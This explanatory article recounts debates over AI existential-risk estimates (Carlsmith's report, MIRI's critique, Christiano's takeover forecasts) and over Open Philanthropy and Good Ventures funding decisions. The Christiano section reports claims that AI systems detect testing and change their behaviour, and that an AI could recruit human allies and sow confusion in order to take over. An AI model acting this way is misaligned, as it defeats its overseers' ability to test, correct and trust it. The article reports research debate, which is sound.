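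Other reviewers assigned probabilities to the same six premises and got very different totals, so the format does not force a low answer. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures multiply to about 44 percent, though he put the overall risk at 65 percent, partly because he shared the worry about multiplying stages. Ben Garfinkel's figures multiply to 0.4 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third premise 0.1 percent, ended up at 0.00002 percent.

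Carlsmith acknowledged that his six premises left out some disasters, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity or releasing one by accident. He therefore called his total a lower bound, but thought the missing cases added only a percentage point or two. Soares also thought his own total left some cases out, but he did not rely on them to explain most of the gap between the two estimates. Putting Soares's figures for only the third and fifth premises into Carlsmith's calculation raises the total from 5 to 27 percent. Using Soares's figures for only the other four premises raises it to 13 percent.

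Soares proposed also arguing in the other direction, by listing what survival requires. If humanity needed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, illustrative chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent would give only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. Lists of alternatives can also mislead, as the title of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Four independent routes to disaster, each with a modest 30 percent chance, produce a combined risk of 76 percent.

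MIRI's objection is a good reason to distrust 5 percent as a precise figure, but it does not establish Soares's 77 percent. He also needed his claims about reckless companies and wasted warnings to reach that figure, and those claims could be wrong however he arranged them.

### Where opinion stands

In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he did not revise the six individual figures. The last four multiply to 9.9 percent, so treating the first two premises as certain, as most forecasters now come close to doing, nearly doubles his original total.

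Open Philanthropy paid for 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, to assess the report. In May 2023 their median estimate of the overall risk was 1 percent. They were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises, including the difficulty of alignment, but gave the fifth only 5 percent, compared with his 40 percent. They expected trouble but thought people would cope with it. Carlsmith shifted only somewhat toward their view because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

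Yudkowsky was still angry about the report in December 2025, when he called it a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He also alleged that such estimates had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants. Rohin Shah replied that a 10 percent risk still seemed reasonable to him, since little evidence had emerged either way.

Paul Christiano, who had commented on Carlsmith's draft in 2021, gave a much higher estimate in November 2026. Opening the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he put the chance at "something like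 a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1. He was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Carlsmith had put the chance of roughly the same event at about 5 percent over nearly fifty years.

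Some of Christiano's arguments address the two premises Carlsmith doubted most. Carlsmith expected testing to catch many problems, but Christiano said that AI systems can now tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Carlsmith also hoped that a frightening failure would unite people against the danger, but Christiano thought an AI could recruit human allies and create enough confusion that the public would not know whether to blame the AI, the companies or the government. The argument about testing has firmer evidence, since the second argument describes something that has not happened.

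Christiano's position still differed from MIRI's. He hoped that AI systems would help solve alignment during a period of very rapid progress, though Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarized him as thinking that no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. MIRI wants an international halt, whereas Christiano asked companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people agreed with him.

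## Whether long forecasts and low risk estimates steered the grants

Cotra and Carlsmith published their estimates under their own names and warned readers not to take them as Open Philanthropy's official position. Yudkowsky thought the estimates had governed its grants anyway. On 20 December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, inviting anyone with inside knowledge of the funder to contradict him. He said people kept asking him privately what he thought of effective altruism, and he felt guilty about improvising answers that effective altruists had no chance to rebut.

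### The charge

Yudkowsky believed that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, particularly its Oxford wing, had a median forecast of about 30 years or more until AGI and put the chance of utter ruin below 10 percent. He cited Cotra's AGI forecast and Carlsmith's 5 percent risk estimate. He thought that these figures came from invalid reasoning, that they determined the funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of views he considered saner. He also thought that staff who disagreed were free to say so but had no power over the money.

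His only first-hand evidence was his recollection of a conversation. He wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the funder's view, that a worldview like theirs would control MIRI's chances of a grant, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money. He gave no names or date. Open Philanthropy awarded the last of MIRI's four grants in February 2020 and Carlsmith's draft appeared in 2021, so the advice probably concerned a later request. Nobody who replied to the LessWrong copy confirmed or denied the conversation.

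Before he would change his mind, Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people who expected AGI sooner or estimated higher risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He did not count internal debate, forum posts by mid-level staff, or invitations for dissenters to give talks and come to parties. He counted only opinions from before ChatGPT, because he suspected that the staff had arrived at whatever opinions earned them the fewest contemptuous looks from people they cared about. After ChatGPT, forecasting AGI within 30 years no longer lost anyone much respect.

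He also refused to give credit for hedged warnings, and explained why with a story about a sinking steamship. The ship has hit an iceberg, you are shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few begin to listen. Then someone in a much more expensive suit announces that, by their expert analysis, the ship has a 10 percent chance of sinking as early as next week, and that there is a 25 percent chance this would cause serious harms, such as passengers having to swim to their destination. The speaker has acknowledged some danger but made everyone less likely to go to the lifeboats.

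The story works only if the passengers would have listened without the man in the suit. Yudkowsky agreed that this mattered. He guessed that Open Philanthropy believed even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without the funder, but he wasn't sure that was true. He thought only ChatGPT had broken the deadlock, and that Open Philanthropy's influence after that was strongly negative. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a safety group also funded by Open Philanthropy, answered that getting more people to take MIRI seriously had never been one of the funder's core aims. He also thought the story was a poor comparison, because for it to fit, the man in the suit would have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

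Both of Yudkowsky's examples had crossed his thresholds before ChatGPT was released. Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10 percent in May 2022, and by that August Cotra's median was 2040, only 18 years away. Cotra was also forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year. That is a higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense. Matthew Barnett said on the Effective Altruism Forum that his own median for transformative AI was still around 2045, and that nothing had yet falsified Cotra's date.

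### What people at the funder believed

Rohin Shah conceded more of the charge than anyone else who defended Open Philanthropy. Shah, now at Google DeepMind, did his doctorate at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and he said he had known something of its views beyond what was public. He said that if he had to attribute beliefs to the whole organization around 2020, they would be a median forecast of about 30 years and a 10 percent chance of utter ruin. He thought this was a reasonable simplification, though it left out a great deal of detail.

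Shlegeris thought it left out too much. He said many staff believed at the time that AI would probably come in under 30 years and that the risk was above 10 percent. He had found Carlsmith's report silly when it appeared, and he thought most people working on the AI grants had put the risk of takeover higher than Carlsmith did.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, gave the most precise account. He said a November 2021 post was probably the best public record of what he believed then and for several years before.

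| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 80 or 90% |

By December 2025 Karnofsky gave more than even odds by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier forecast dates might count as bad. He said in his defence that he knew of very few people who had contradicted him at the time with comparably specific forecasts that now looked better. He said Daniel Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in one exchange, and that Yudkowsky's remarks had implied early dates but tended to be vague.

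Karnofsky's record does not fit the charge that he thought the risk of ruin was low. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10 percent or over 90 percent. Yudkowsky complained that "takeover" might include pleasant outcomes. Another commenter took Karnofsky to mean something catastrophic and thought the lower limit was helpful to state. Karnofsky then endorsed a comment by Habryka, apparently this one, as describing his view for most of the period. In 2025 he would have lowered only the upper limit, to around 50 percent. These limits show which estimates he took seriously, not what his own estimate was, but they rule out a confident belief that the risk was below 10 percent.

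Some of the funder's advisers may have expected AI sooner than they said publicly. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take seriously the possibility that AI would arrive early, but they demanded secrecy because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had expected AI in 10 to 20 years. If these memories are right, Yudkowsky was wrong about what the advisers believed, but he had reason to complain about what the public heard.

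Yudkowsky's remark about Oxford was weaker. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, to draw curves of when they expected AGI, without seeing one another's. Ord reported the eight median dates on the Effective Altruism Forum as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, only 17 years ahead. Ord's own date was also 2034, which counters Yudkowsky's complaint about long timelines, but he put the existential risk from AI at 10 percent, which does not counter the complaint about low estimates of ruin. MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky named as typical of the group, admitted that his own timelines had been wrong.

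In 2017, MIRI's staff were not confident that AGI would arrive early either. MIRI wrote that its researchers disagreed about the timing, and that their combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by about 2035.

### Whether the beliefs decided the grants

Shah accepted Yudkowsky's figures but denied that they had much effect on grants for technical research. He argued that funders of this work almost always want to act on the cases where AI comes early or is very dangerous, because they can influence those most easily. Shlegeris agreed, and estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at cases where AI arrives in less than 30 years and the risk is above 10 percent. He thought its staff would have funded very different projects if they had chosen grants only on the assumption that AI was far off and probably safe.

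A funder's median forecast for AI's arrival can affect its grants less than one might expect. Suppose a funder gives a 15 percent chance to AI arriving within 20 years and thinks that a grant made now does five times as much good in that case. Early arrival then accounts for 47 percent of the grant's expected benefit (0.15 × 5, or 0.75 units, against 0.85 for later arrival). If the grant does ten times as much good, the share is 64 percent. So a funder with a median of 2050 might sensibly aim most of its money at the 2030s. The probability of early arrival still matters, because raising it to 50 percent, with the fivefold advantage, lifts the share from 47 to 83 percent. A funder who thought that way would probably also spend faster.

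A 2016 post by Karnofsky on Open Philanthropy's view of advanced AI supported part of Shlegeris's case. In it, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10 percent. He wrote that AI would probably still be one of the organization's causes without this belief, but that the belief was important to giving it such a high priority. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had offered no comparable evidence about the risk of ruin.

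The OpenAI grant supports his view on timelines. OpenAI, which MIRI distrusted, received $30 million five years before ChatGPT, and one of the funder's stated reasons was the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In 2016 the funder had counted the same chance against MIRI's research, so a funder with shorter timelines and the same opinion of that research might have given MIRI less.

Whether this answers Yudkowsky depends on what he meant by a dissenting view. A 10 percent chance of AI within 20 years is consistent with a median estimate of 30 years, and he had said in advance that publicly conceding such a chance was part of the problem. But he had asked about control of the money, and staff can base grants on a possibility they think unlikely if they consider it the most important one to prepare for.

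Karnofsky argued that good decisions don't require good forecasts. He compared a grantmaker to a trader, who has to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the position but does not need a full set of probabilities for its future price. He said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He had thought a 10 to 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and a bold bet compared with what most people believed.

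Karnofsky also thought doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse. Many of them had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some had wanted Open Philanthropy to give out as much money as anyone could absorb. MIRI has since moved some way toward Karnofsky's view on the balance between research and policy, ranking policy and communications above research in 2024. This does not show that Open Philanthropy's policy grants were well chosen, and Karnofsky did not say whether it should have paid people to warn the public earlier. Shah didn't know how willing Open Philanthropy had been to support such work, though he recalled few projects in 2020 that were ready for money.

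Yudkowsky mainly answered that the funder's outlook had spoiled the research it paid for, regardless of the dates the grants targeted. He expected papers to do more harm than good if grantmakers told researchers that AI was probably many years off and wouldn't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case. He blamed both the selection of who got funded and the researchers' sense of what served their financial interests. Shlegeris called this a poor description of the attitudes of the funder's staff.

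Shah had anticipated the argument about bread and butter. While he was at the Berkeley centre, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person declined to give it because the staff did not want grantees to fit their opinions to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his colleagues were too opinionated to be swayed. His account is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling MIRI which premises to address. They could both be true, since staff can be careful with one grantee and frank with another, and grantees can still read what a funder has published on other questions.

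Shah acknowledged that researchers might have conformed anyway. He thought some communities had deferred a good deal to Open Philanthropy, mostly because of its reputation for careful thinking and less because of its money, and that rationalists defer to Yudkowsky for the same reason. He thought both groups underestimate how much they defer.

### Which views Open Philanthropy promoted

Yudkowsky also accused the funder of lending its prestige to the wrong forecasts. Shah said he recalled nothing mainly meant to promote the forecasts, and that staff published reports to improve the discussion. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, thought Yudkowsky was right about the direction in which his beliefs had differed from other people's but overstated the difference. He saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and let others argue with it. Yudkowsky agreed that the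 staff were earnest, but replied that they had failed to realize how hard it is to keep beliefs from shifting toward what pleases funders and friends.

Open Philanthropy also produced a forecast with a shorter timeline, Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model, which had a median of 2043. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

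Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, which is suspicious timing on Yudkowsky's theory. Shah argued that a big, broken organization could not have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy, told its staff and polished a suppressed report in two months. An engineer who had worked heavily on the model then said that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest. Davidson spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the model's robustness, the engineer said, and had an essentially final report well before ChatGPT.

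The engineer's account shows that ChatGPT did not inspire the forecast, and that an Open Philanthropy employee spent at least a year developing a view closer to Yudkowsky's. It gives weaker support to Shah's point about suppression. If the report was nearly finished before ChatGPT, a nervous management would only have had to approve its release afterward. Nobody produced evidence that this happened, and outside reviews often delayed the funder's reports. But a report published in January 2023 could not have helped warn the public before ChatGPT, which was half of what Yudkowsky had asked about.

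Cotra's report led some people to forecast earlier dates. Kokotajlo changed its inputs to values he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, people did not admit that their intuitions came first. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe. Another commenter had very little respect for the judgement of anyone who put the risk at only about 10 percent, but still thought Yudkowsky was too harsh about Cotra, because many effective altruists had expected AI even later than she did and her report pushed them in the right direction.

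### The 2023 Worldviews Contest

Yudkowsky's most checkable claim was that Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views predictably gave all the money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared this to criticizing Stalin by saying that the country needs two Stalins, meaning that an institution that wants to look open to criticism rewards critics who want more of what it already believes.

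Schukraft (2022) announced the contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* on 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT came out. It replaced a larger contest planned by the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had just collapsed. Open Philanthropy (2023) said it wanted new considerations that could influence its views on AI timelines and AI risk, and offered $225,000 for six winning entries. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Rules*, people could enter from 9 March to 31 May 2023. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a summary of the terms, entries had to be original, in English and first published after 23 September 2022. Entrants could submit several essays but win only once.

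The judges chose from 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists six winning entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow jointly argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope disputed an argument, based on human evolution, that AI would suddenly escape its training. David Wheaton thought AI was very unlikely to become deceptive by default, and Michael Cohen thought that systems trained to imitate people were probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff used historical comparisons to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Alex Bates reworked a calculation like Carlsmith's and concluded that most plausible combinations of its inputs implied a low risk.

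Yudkowsky was right about where the prizes went. Schukraft confirmed in a comment that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy. An extra $75,000 prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run a tournament where superforecasters were also less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff.

Schukraft did not find this surprising, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own view. He added that the entries had not moved the judges much and that other staff might have picked different winners. The search for challenges explains only part of the result, because an essay arguing that AI was closer or more dangerous than Open Philanthropy believed would also have challenged its view. If the good entries had been evenly split between the two directions and the judges had no preference between them, the chance of six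 sceptical winners would have been one in 64. If four fifths of the good entries had been sceptical, it would have been about one in four. Without knowing what the other 129 entries argued, nobody can tell whether the judges were biased or the entries were mostly sceptical.

The contest also fits poorly with the rest of Yudkowsky's theory. The judges decided in mid-2023, when, by his account, forecasting early dates no longer carried a social penalty and a median beyond 30 years had become embarrassing. If staff opinions simply followed social pressure, the essay about slow markets was an odd choice for a prize. The prizes were also tiny next to the $575 million that Good Ventures paid out on Open Philanthropy's advice that year, so they are weak evidence of what determined the large grants.

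Yudkowsky suspected that paid forecasters had sensed the same demand. His example was a group of superforecasters who supposedly told a funder there was a 1 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did win one by then. A commenter looked up the tournament he seemed to mean and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5 percent. The thread contains no source for the lower figure. The commenter added that in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, while Cotra had predicted in 2020 that one would cost $1 billion by 2025. Superforecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy should have come closer to its own numbers.

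Yudkowsky answered that the funder wanted disagreement, but only in favor of later dates and less danger. The commenter thought one could as easily argue that the funder would want forecasters more alarmed than itself, so that it would look moderate. Open Philanthropy also paid nothing specifically for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, though it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research that December. Yudkowsky accepted that he should shift somewhat toward the simpler explanation that the superforecasters were honestly mistaken.

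### Records that would settle it

The public grant database isn't enough to settle the question, as one exchange in the thread showed. A commenter searched it for payments connected to forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had commissioned. The commenter found none and concluded that Open Philanthropy had probably not paid for the forecasts. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the search failed because the money went directly to Hypermind, the company that ran them.

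The investigators' internal write-ups would be much better evidence. Each sets out the case for a grant, so a sample from 2016 to 2022 could show how often staff justified AI grants by the chance that advanced AI would arrive within 20 years, and whether they rejected any project because it assumed AI would arrive sooner or turn out worse than they believed. Rejections matter more than awards here, because Shlegeris's estimate that most of the money targeted early and dangerous scenarios could be correct even if the funder routinely refused people who considered those scenarios likely.

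For MIRI, the relevant file would be the one on any request for renewal after the 2020 grant. If the investigator cited Cotra's dates or Carlsmith's risk estimate as a reason for a small grant or none, Yudkowsky would be right about the case he knew best. If the investigator cited doubts about MIRI's research, as in 2016, Yudkowsky would have mistaken a disagreement about that research for one about timelines and risk. A commenter's rumour suggests another possible reason, that academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks and Open Philanthropy feared for its credibility if it seemed too close. Staff emails might confirm that, but a formal write-up might not mention it.

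Even complete files could omit the kind of influence Yudkowsky described. He remembered staff explaining in conversation which premises MIRI should address. If an organization hears this and decides not to apply, there is no write-up.

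## Good Ventures' 2024 exclusions and Habryka's exchange with Moskovitz

In June 2024 Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would no longer fund certain kinds of work, regardless of what the staff thought of it. This limit was explicit, whereas Yudkowsky could only infer which opinions influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. Lightcone was among the organizations that lost a funder. Its leader, Oliver Habryka, argued at length with Dustin Moskovitz about the decision in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

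Moskovitz's comments there now appear under an anonymous label, but other people replied to him by name, and a forum user later pointed out that archived copies show which comments are his.

### An announcement without a list

Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", narrow areas within its larger programs that together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of any one program. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term, though it expected its total giving to keep rising. It said rapid growth had overstretched its leaders, who now wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to and had the energy to follow. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Good Ventures was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

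Five percent of Good Ventures' 2023 grants would be about $29 million, which could be most of the money in a field as small as shrimp welfare.

Berger (2024) relayed the news to the forum on 14 June in *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to foresee it. He called such heavy reliance on one donor a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. He said Open Philanthropy would now hold grants that took up Good Ventures' limited attention to a higher standard, and he invited other donors to fund what Good Ventures would not.

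Neither Good Ventures nor Berger published a list of the excluded areas. Readers asked for one because other donors and people starting organizations needed to know where money had become scarce. Moskovitz declined to discuss specific decisions because he thought every detail gave critics more to attack. He mainly meant effective altruists, who in his experience answered each explanation with a longer argument. Outsiders have therefore had to work out the list from scattered remarks.

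Berger himself named one area, research on whether digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own) deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject, but Good Ventures would not fund it. Good Ventures was refusing to enter a new area rather than leaving one it already funded.

The best evidence on animals comes from a grantee, the research group Rethink Priorities. Someone from the group wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion held a few months later, that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. This money had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects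 had no secure funding. Moskovitz's comments fit this account, since he gave insect welfare as an example of work he had long considered without being convinced. The overall farm animal budget did not shrink, because Good Ventures intended to spend the money on other farm animal work.

Habryka is the main source on the exclusion of rationalist work. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, published in November 2024, he wrote that Open Philanthropy could not make grants through Good Ventures to projects involved in "rationality community building", even if most of a project's benefit came through AI researchers who were not rationalists. He found the boundaries confusing and thought the funder was still settling them, but he considered Lightcone "solidly out". Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes a harsher version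 of this passage, under which almost any amount of community building would disqualify a project. Habryka probably toned it down after publication.

Habryka was an interested party and was relying on an email and on what he had heard. But Moskovitz had already confirmed the central point in June, when he wrote of the rationalists, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore". He said this held even if supporting them seemed likely to do good on balance.

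### What Lightcone lost

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone before Good Ventures intervened. It recommended $2.96 million over two years, according to its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023). Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

Habryka said that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him without warning that it would fund nothing except LessWrong, before it had asked what his other projects would cost. He had expected to explain his plans further, and concluded that the staff had never seriously considered them. His account slightly overstates the refusal, because the larger grant included some money for exploring new projects.

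The refusal seems to have come from Open Philanthropy's staff. Habryka dated the funding request to about 14 months before the June 2024 discussion, which would be spring 2023. In a later podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Moskovitz grew more concerned about reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. By that chronology, Moskovitz's concern may have had little to do with this first cut.

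The 2024 decision also ruled out funding for LessWrong, although Open Philanthropy had evidence that this money was well spent. In 2020 it asked about 200 people doing promising work on global catastrophic risks what had influenced their careers, and weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be. LessWrong cost about $46 per unit of influence, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Open Philanthropy treated these figures as one consideration among many, and the survey was unlikely to include people who had been harmed or put off.

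Eli Rose had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone. In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted in December 2025, he said he thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for AI safety research, had been strongly positive. But he suspected that extra money for a website written mostly by its users achieves less than extra money for many other grantees. Because Good Ventures had left the whole area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to renew the funding, and Rose was unsure what it would have decided. Lightcone might well have won another grant, but it had not been promised one.

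Habryka said Lightcone had lost two of its three major funders: the Future Fund, which disappeared with FTX, and Open Philanthropy. The third was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For some time, half of whatever its evaluators recommended for Lightcone would go toward $1.29 million that Lightcone in effect owed for help with a legal settlement with FTX's estate. If the three had given equal amounts, one sixth of the old funding remained. By his count, FTX's collapse hurt Lightcone at least as much as Good Ventures did.

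Lightcone had cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million, and much of that change began in 2023. It survived partly because Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave it $1 million that year. When Habryka wrote the November 2024 appeal, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank.

Habryka had less to lose than a typical grantee when he criticized Moskovitz in June 2024, because he had already received an email about the change and Good Ventures had said it would not fund his kind of work. His bluntness is therefore weak evidence of how freely other grantees felt able to speak.

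### A blacklist or a shorter list

Good Ventures said it was reducing the number of areas it worked on. Habryka argued that this did not explain Lightcone's case. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained one of the foundation's priorities, yet Open Philanthropy apparently could no longer fund it. He thought a better description was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people reached while pursuing the same aims as the donors.

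He thought this mattered because nobody yet understands AI risk well enough to say which lines of thought will prove useful. The researchers he knew who studied digital minds had chosen the subject because of how they expected AI to develop. Their findings might affect practical decisions, such as how to control an AI system that might have interests of its own. He wanted funders to judge people by the consistency of their reasoning, the accuracy of their predictions and their record of spotting new opportunities. He argued that judging them by remote effects on one donor's reputation would punish people for following an argument to an unpopular conclusion, and would drive away those whose integrity the field most needed.

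Habryka proposed that Moskovitz let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk, or examine it himself if he had time. Neither option required Moskovitz to like the rationalist community. Habryka argued that if the community was as flawed as Moskovitz believed, its projects would show poor results, and Open Philanthropy could reject them for that reason.

Moskovitz answered that he lacked the time. He said he could not know everyone in the community and had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust by default. He had started with narrower exclusions, but his impressions of a project when he approved a grant had been a poor guide to what happened later. He added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

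That sentence describes a bigger change than the 5 percent figure does. Moskovitz had followed nearly all of Open Philanthropy's recommendations for years. In this area, he now preferred a general rule to his adviser's case-by-case opinion, even though he expected the rule to exclude some good projects. He wrote that he had chosen areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high.

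By this stage, Habryka and Moskovitz mostly agreed about what had happened. Habryka thought Berger's post should have made the blacklist more obvious, but he thanked Moskovitz for clarifying it and said he would not describe the post as lying. Moskovitz accepted that he had used broad strokes. They disagreed about whether a donor should act that way.

A reader asked Berger whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. He replied that individual staff had never been free to approve any grant they liked, that they now faced somewhat more constraint, and that they would disagree about how serious it was. Habryka predicted that, if surveyed, staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, and he called the change huge. Berger appears to have replied, accepting "non-trivial" but leaving "huge" as a matter of judgement.

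### What a donor answers for

Habryka suspected that limited capacity was a polite way for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to say they did not value the work. He also guessed that they wanted to avoid anything that would hurt their public reputation or was "weird" enough to cause them other problems. Moskovitz said he thought the excluded work was valuable in expectation. He called the other guess basically right, but said the problems affected the whole movement, not only his family. Research on digital minds, for example, might persuade the public that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

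Many readers took this as an admission that the exclusions were about public relations, and Moskovitz withdrew the comment. He explained that he had been agreeing with the part about burdens other than money. He said his energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were all scarcer than his money. For a while he had assumed they were as plentiful as the money seemed, and had deferred to others until the strain became too much.

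Two of his examples support this explanation. Funding insect welfare took attention he would rather have given to chickens, cows and pigs, and the number of small areas like it kept growing. He was also anxious about retribution for his national political work in 2024, but he accepted that because he believed in the work. His policy therefore depended on conviction as well as risk. Still, the *Terminator* example was about how the public sees AI safety, so readers had some reason to think public relations was a factor.

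Another commenter noticed that nearly all the bad press about effective altruism over the previous year had concerned AI risk and FTX, whereas Good Ventures was mostly leaving areas that journalists had ignored. Moskovitz agreed that bad press would continue and said he believed in attracting less of it by doing less. The exclusions were poorly suited to avoiding bad press, if that was his main aim.

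Habryka thought Moskovitz was making the burden of defending his grants heavier than it had to be. He argued that people accept billionaires spending fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, so a donor could also fund something useful and decline to defend it.

Moskovitz answered with an example from San Francisco. In 2019 his foundation had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney, though the grant was for unrelated work. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still held him responsible. Publicly stating the facts helped only a little. FTX had not shielded him either, since outsiders saw him as another follower of its founder's worldview.

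Moskovitz told the Boudin story in reply to a proposal that Good Ventures make a single large gift to an independent body that would choose its own grants. He had once suggested this himself, and his team had told him it was naive to think that critics would accept the excuse. Someone agreed that the donor would still take some of the blame, but said the field would gain a funder that made its own decisions. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if nothing else produced real variety among funders.

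The Boudin case is good evidence that the public blames donors for things they did not intend. It doesn't show that donors should give in to such blame, and Habryka warned that visibly giving in would encourage more pressure. But part of Moskovitz's position did not depend on what anybody else thought. He wrote that he felt responsible for what his money led to, and that he was trying to return to acting on his own values after years of funding things he had doubts about. Habryka's argument about yachts does not answer that, because a yacht owner who dislikes what happens on board is still responsible for it even if nobody asked.

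### The Manifest conference

The question of responsibility was especially pointed because of Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Its organizers held it at Lighthaven. The 2024 conference had just drawn criticism for its choice of speakers and the presence of people with racist views. Moskovitz did not name the event in the exchange, but he wrote that he no longer wanted to see someone he loathed receive a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". A forum user who reviewed Moskovitz's comments the following year concluded that Manifest was among his reasons, along with a longer history of problems that he had left vague.

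Moskovitz blamed a rationalist habit that its defenders call decoupling, which means judging a claim separately from its author's other beliefs. He thought the habit made room for people with extreme views, even at events that rationalists merely hosted. Over time, he wrote, it had become a kind of purity test, in which the community welcomed the most fringe figures as long as they held one unpopular but true opinion.

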